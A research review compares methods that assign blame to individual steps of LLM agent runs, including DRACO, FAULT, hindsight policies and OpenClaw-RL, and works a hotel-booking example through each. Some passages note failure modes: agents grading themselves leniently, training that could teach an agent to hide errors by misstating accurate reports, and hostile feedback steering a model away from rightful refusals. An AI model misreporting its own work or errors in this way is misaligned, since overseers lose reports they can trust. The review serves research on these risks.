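*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit across whole agent runs. A judging model, GPT-5.4, reads several attempts at a task and writes pass-or-fail criteria. It then marks each attempt against them and cites the steps responsible for each verdict. As in GRPO, an attempt gets a positive advantage if it passes more criteria than others in its group and a negative one if it passes fewer.

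DRACO divides that advantage among the steps. If $p_j$ passed criteria and $f_j$ failed criteria cite step $j$, the step's quality and its weight are

$$Q_j = \frac{p_j}{p_j+f_j}, \qquad w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if the advantage is positive or zero}\\ 1-Q_j & \text{if it is negative}\end{cases}$$

Step $j$'s share of the total push is $w_j/\sum_k w_k$, regardless of the step's length. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps.

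Suppose the Lyon booking has a negative advantage and the judge returns these verdicts:

| Criterion | Verdict | Step cited |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the dates in the request | Fail | 2, the wrong month |
| Records the cancellation terms correctly | Fail | 7, the false note |
| Checks the price against the budget | Pass | 6, the price |
| Compares the form with the request before paying | Fail | 11, the payment |

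Steps 2, 7 and 11 have a quality of 0 and a weight of 1. Step 6 has a quality of 1, so it gets no blame. Their average quality is 0.25, which gives each of the eight uncited steps a weight of 0.75. The weights add up to 9, so the wrong month and the false note get 11% of the blame each. The eight uncited steps get 8.3% each, or two thirds in total.

In any run of $M$ steps, an uncited step gets exactly $1/M$ of the blame, because it is given the average weight of the cited steps. DRACO therefore only moves blame among the cited steps. In the one run that Gandhi and colleagues trace in full, the criteria cite six of the seven steps, so DRACO can redistribute all but one seventh of the blame. But if a complaint led to citations of only three steps in a run of 400, over 99% of the blame would be spread evenly across the other 397.

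The payment appears in the table because of DRACO's rule for omissions. The judge must cite at least one step for every pass or fail, so if the agent failed to do something, the judge cites the step where it should have acted, or the last step by which it had to act. SIRCA can give a missing action its own place in a graph, but training can only change the probability of something the agent wrote. Penalising the payment makes the agent less likely to pay straight after filling in a form. That leaves more probability for other actions, including a check, but doesn't teach the agent to make one.

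The next table shows how many tasks an agent completed on the standard test set of AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 69.4% |
| Random rewards | 74.0% |
| Reward from the tasks' own tests | 80.0% |
| Fixed criteria | 81.1% |
| Fixed criteria with credit for each step | 81.9% |
| New criteria for each task | 82.1% |
| New criteria with credit for each step | 85.3% |

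Step credit added 3.2 points with new criteria but only 0.8 with fixed ones. The rule can't distinguish between a run's steps when all the verdicts on the run are the same, which happened in 76% of runs with fixed criteria and 48% with the full method. A complaint such as "I can't cancel this room" could supply the kind of specific criterion the rule needs, but nobody has tested this.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't establish that credit reaches the right steps, since an agent can improve even when the wrong steps get the credit. They also didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so some of the 3.2 points could be luck.

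### Penalties that need a quotation

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, checked where the penalties were applied. In their method, FAULT, a strong model first reads completed runs and records each error's type, its step and an exact quotation from that step. Ordinary code rejects any quotation that doesn't appear in the step. The agent learns to write such diagnoses, and it diagnoses its own runs during reinforcement learning.

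Each type of error has a price, which the method estimates by comparing how often the error occurs in successful and failed attempts at the same task. If $h_t$ is the total price of the verified errors at step $t$, a run with a penalty budget of $P$ gives that step a penalty of

$$\delta_t = P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}$$

In the Lyon booking, suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong date and 0.5 for a false note, and the budget is 0.3. The plan at step 2 loses 0.2, the note at step 7 loses 0.1, and the other ten steps lose nothing. The reward for the final outcome still applies to every step, so those ten still share some of the blame.

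A separate language model marked the decisive step in each of 300 failed runs. FAULT put its largest penalty on exactly that step in 82 runs, compared with 21 for GiGPO, a method that compares attempts passing through the same situation. Zhu and colleagues also ranked the steps of each run by penalty and averaged $1/\text{rank}$ for the marked step, allowing an error of one step, so a method that always ranked the marked step first would score 1. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266.

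This is the most direct evidence on placement for any of these methods, but the largest penalty still fell on a different step in 73% of the runs. The reference labels also came from a model, which may make some of the same mistakes as FAULT. Before reinforcement learning began, the agent's own diagnoses placed the main error within two steps of the teacher's location only 48% of the time, below the 60% threshold Zhu and colleagues had set.

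The check on quotations is useful, but it would confirm only that the Lyon agent wrote "free cancellation" at step 7. Confirming that the note was false requires the hotel's page.

An agent that grades itself may also grade too leniently. When Gandhi and colleagues had their agent act as its own judge, it passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked as failed, and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had marked as passed. Zhu and colleagues guard against one cause of this leniency by not rewarding or penalizing the diagnoses themselves, so the agent gains nothing directly by reporting fewer errors.

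FAULT helped most in long tasks. Trained from the same starting model, it scored 10.4 points higher than GiGPO on household tasks of up to 30 steps and 5.0 points higher on shopping tasks of up to 15. It scored 2.7 points lower on search questions that allowed at most four steps, where the outcome comes soon after any mistake.

### Reading blame from changed probabilities

A model can also assign blame without naming a step. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) builds on the observation that a model often gives a better answer after seeing the user's objection. The method adds the objection to the original prompt and computes the probability that the same model would then assign to each word it wrote. These new probabilities form the hindsight policy.

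Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the response and $o$ the user's next message. A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the effect of the message on the response splits into one term per token:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,o)}{\pi(y\mid x)} = \sum_i A_i, \qquad A_i = \log \pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

The method uses $A_i$ as the advantage of token $i$. The advantage is negative if the message makes the token less likely, positive if more likely, and zero if the message makes no difference. Training with these advantages moves the original policy towards the hindsight policy, so the model learns to answer as if it had been given the objection in advance.

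In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Given that reply, "YES" is still a good answer, but the model should stop there. The comma is the first sign that it didn't, so the comma's probability is likely to fall a lot. The probabilities of the words after it may fall less, because each is calculated given the preceding words, and more text will probably follow "YES,".

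The wording of the prompt matters. Kleine Buening and colleagues tell the model that it is seeing a future user message and should use it to guide its answer. If the model instead treated the message as evidence of what it had already written, the signs would be reversed. For example, "I said May" is a typical reply to an agent that booked March, so treating it as evidence would make "March" more likely.

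Now take the word "March" at step 2 of the Lyon booking, with invented probabilities. Suppose the model gave it 0.6 when it wrote the plan, and would give it 0.1 after seeing "I said May". The advantage is

$$\log 0.1 - \log 0.6 \approx -1.79$$

After "It went wrong after the search", the probability might fall only to 0.55, since the complaint doesn't mention dates:

$$\log 0.55 - \log 0.6 \approx -0.09$$

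Training on the specific complaint discourages the error about 20 times as strongly as training on the vague one. The vague complaint could even reinforce the error. If the model took "after the search" to mean that the plan was fine and raised the probability of "March" to 0.65, the advantage would be +0.08, and training would make the wrong month more likely.

### Training on real conversations

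Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. These gave about 50,000 examples of a response and the user's next message. The table shows the results for two sizes of the open model Qwen3. The last column is for training on an equally large random sample of conversations, not selected for feedback.

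| Test | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after | 8B, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, instructions a program can check | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

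The smaller model got much better at general requests but lost 1.2 points in mathematics and coding. The larger model improved on every test when trained on the selected conversations, but lost 0.6 points in mathematics and coding when trained on the random sample. Imitation doesn't explain the gains, because the responses in the data came from older models. Training the 4B model to copy those responses lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

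These users were real, but they were chatting rather than supervising agents. The same paper tests whether a model can adapt to one person's taste, using language models to play the users and judge the results. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version over 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted.

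Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked at messages unrelated to the response, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4 after the model had drafted an email. The advantages were close to zero, though some were slightly positive. A change of subject seems to act as neutral or mildly positive feedback, which is risky if users often move on without mentioning an error.

### Votes and hints

OpenClaw-RL, which Wang and colleagues built to train agents on users' replies, combines a verdict with changed probabilities. For the verdict, a judging model reads the agent's turn and whatever came next, then scores the turn +1, −1 or 0. It does this several times, and the majority score becomes the reward for the whole turn.

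If the reply also says what to do differently, the judge condenses it into a hint. For "you should have checked the file first", the vote would be −1 and the hint might be to read the file before editing it. The system adds the hint to the prompt and measures how the probabilities of possible words change, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the user's own message. Hints are rarer than votes, which every scored turn gets, but they carry more information.

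Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. They counted how many sessions it took until the agent's first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The average was 10.3 sessions with both votes and hints, 14.1 with votes alone, and 29.7 with hints alone.

The system writes several candidate hints and chooses the one that keeps most of the agent's likely words likely. A hint that would require a completely different response changes the probabilities too sharply for stable training. In a test with a larger agent, the agent needed about 12.5 sessions with hints chosen this way, 16.1 with hints chosen at random, and 15.8 with votes alone. Badly chosen hints can thus cancel the benefit of using hints.

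The simulated users cared about style. The student disliked bold text and numbered lists, the assistant wanted gradings of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm comments. Failures to meet these preferences are visible in the reply itself, so the experiment did not test whether the system can find an error made many turns earlier.

### When the fault is many turns back

OpenClaw-RL treats each new message as a reaction to the turn just before it, and Kleine Buening and colleagues pair each message with the response it follows. This works for a complaint like "I said YES or NO only", which is about the previous response. But in the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the median distance from fault to symptom was 67% of the run's length.

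In the Lyon booking, the turn before "I said May" is step 12, where the agent truthfully reports that it booked 14 to 16 March. If the system scores only that turn, it penalizes the word "March" in an accurate report. The agent has already paid, so all it could change at step 12 is the report, by writing "May" and misstating the booking. Training on many such complaints could teach an agent to hide its errors from the people most likely to catch them, and would leave the plan at step 2 uncorrected.

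One reply is that the formula for $A_i$ doesn't limit a message to scoring the latest turn. A system can put the complaint at the start of the run and score every step the agent wrote. The table shows this for "I said May", again with invented probabilities.

| Where "March" appears | Probability before | Probability after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, the plan | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
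| Step 3, the hotel search | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.75 |
| Step 10, the form | 0.99 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| Step 12, the report | 0.98 | 0.70 | −0.34 |

The plan now gets just over half of the total penalty. At step 2 the agent was reading a request for May, so the complaint easily steers it back to May. By step 12 the March booking has already been made, and the complaint has less effect. If real models behave like this, the method would penalise the origin of an error more than its later copies, without anyone having to trace the error. Real models may not behave this way, and even in this example the honest report still gets a penalty. A safer system would leave truthful reports out of the update, or trace the complaint first and score only the steps on its path.

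No published experiment seems to have scored a whole agent run against a user's complaint. A first test wouldn't need any training. Researchers could take runs in which the step at fault is already labelled, write a complaint about each, and check whether the largest falls in probability occur at that step.

### A separate diagnosis for each turn

The closest evidence comes from *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). After each run, a model (by default the agent itself) reads the full record and the outcome, then writes a short diagnosis of each turn, sometimes with a suggested correction. A second copy of the agent then scores the words of each turn, given that turn's diagnosis. This copy gets information about the agent's later actions only through the diagnosis.

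This restriction matters because showing the scoring model more information can make training worse. The table gives a small agent's success rates in simulated retail customer service, where a language model plays the customer, and on a simulated shopping website.

| What the scoring model sees | Retail | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| A successful run of the same task | 22.5% | 17.4% |
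| The final outcome | 28.2% | 33.9% |
| The tool's response to the turn | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| The diagnosis | 33.9% | 63.1% |
| The diagnosis, the response and the outcome | 34.9% | 68.8% |

When the scoring model was given a successful run, it rewarded actions for matching that run, even when they didn't suit the agent's own situation. With the diagnosis, it had a description of what was wrong but nothing to copy. Training on the diagnoses, with one attempt at each task, also did slightly better than GRPO, which used eight attempts at each and reached 33.2% and 65.0%.

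Liu and colleagues also trained the agent to imitate the corrections suggested in the same diagnoses, which gave 29.1% on retail tasks. This method trains the agent on the wrong corrections as well as the right ones. Turning each diagnosis into a single reward for the turn gave 31.4%, but this loses the information about which words were at fault.

The diagnoses also moved blame from the symptom to the cause. In one run, the agent should have asked for a customer's name but instead made up an identity and searched for it. The tool replied only that it had found no such user. A scoring model given this reply assigned blame mainly to the invented name, whereas one given the diagnosis assigned it to the decision to search. In turns where the agent used the wrong tool, the diagnoses raised the share of the training signal on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6%. This is good evidence that they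 help place blame within a turn, but it doesn't show that the method finds the right turn.

One of the researchers checked 75 of the agent's diagnoses and found 59% correct, 9% partly correct, 17% wrong and 15% without useful content. The agent repeatedly blamed the latest turn instead of the earlier one where the run went wrong. Attaching a reply to the preceding turn makes the same mistake whenever the fault lies earlier.

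Liu and colleagues' data included no complaints. The diagnosing model could be given a complaint along with the record. A complaint such as "I said May" would give it something definite to look for. "It went wrong after the search" would probably help much less, and could draw the model's attention away from step 2.

### Mistaken and insincere complaints

All of this assumes that the complaint is justified. Suppose the Lyon user had asked for March by mistake and then complained, "I said May." The prompt would contain the request for March and an instruction to be guided by the complaint. That instruction would probably make "March" less likely, and training would penalise the agent for reading the request correctly.

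A user could also complain in bad faith, for instance by objecting whenever the agent rightly refuses a request. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless from hostile feedback, and that users could exploit continual adaptation to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest the hindsight prompt could include principles for interpreting what users say, but don't test this.

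Some of the methods limit the effect of one bad complaint. Wang and colleagues cap the change in log probability, at 1 in their experiments with personal agents, so a fall of 1.79 for "March" would count only as 1. The cap reduces the effect of a true complaint as much as that of a false one. Where possible, it seems better to check the complaint against the record, as SIRCA does with quotations. We can check whether the request says May, but there is no such check for "the tone was rude". Even an accurate complaint can ask for something the agent shouldn't do.

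### Letting a new attempt decide

MulFeRL uses the feedback only to guide a new attempt, not to penalise the old run. A verifier, such as a program that checks the answer, determines what training reinforces.

For the Lyon booking, the agent would be shown the complaint "I said May" and try again in a simulated copy of the website. If it books a refundable room for the right nights, the verifier passes the attempt and training reinforces it. Nobody has to trace the complaint to step 2. A false complaint also does less harm, because an attempt that follows it will fail a check based on the original request. The restart experiments with desktop agents suggest that this kind of guidance can work.

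Assigning credit is also a problem in the new attempt. If one reward covers the whole run, training reinforces a pointless search along with the choice of the right month. The approach also needs a task the agent can repeat safely and a verifier that checks everything the user cares about. A program that checked only the dates would pass a May booking with no right to cancel, and it would give the false note about cancellation the same reward as the correct month.
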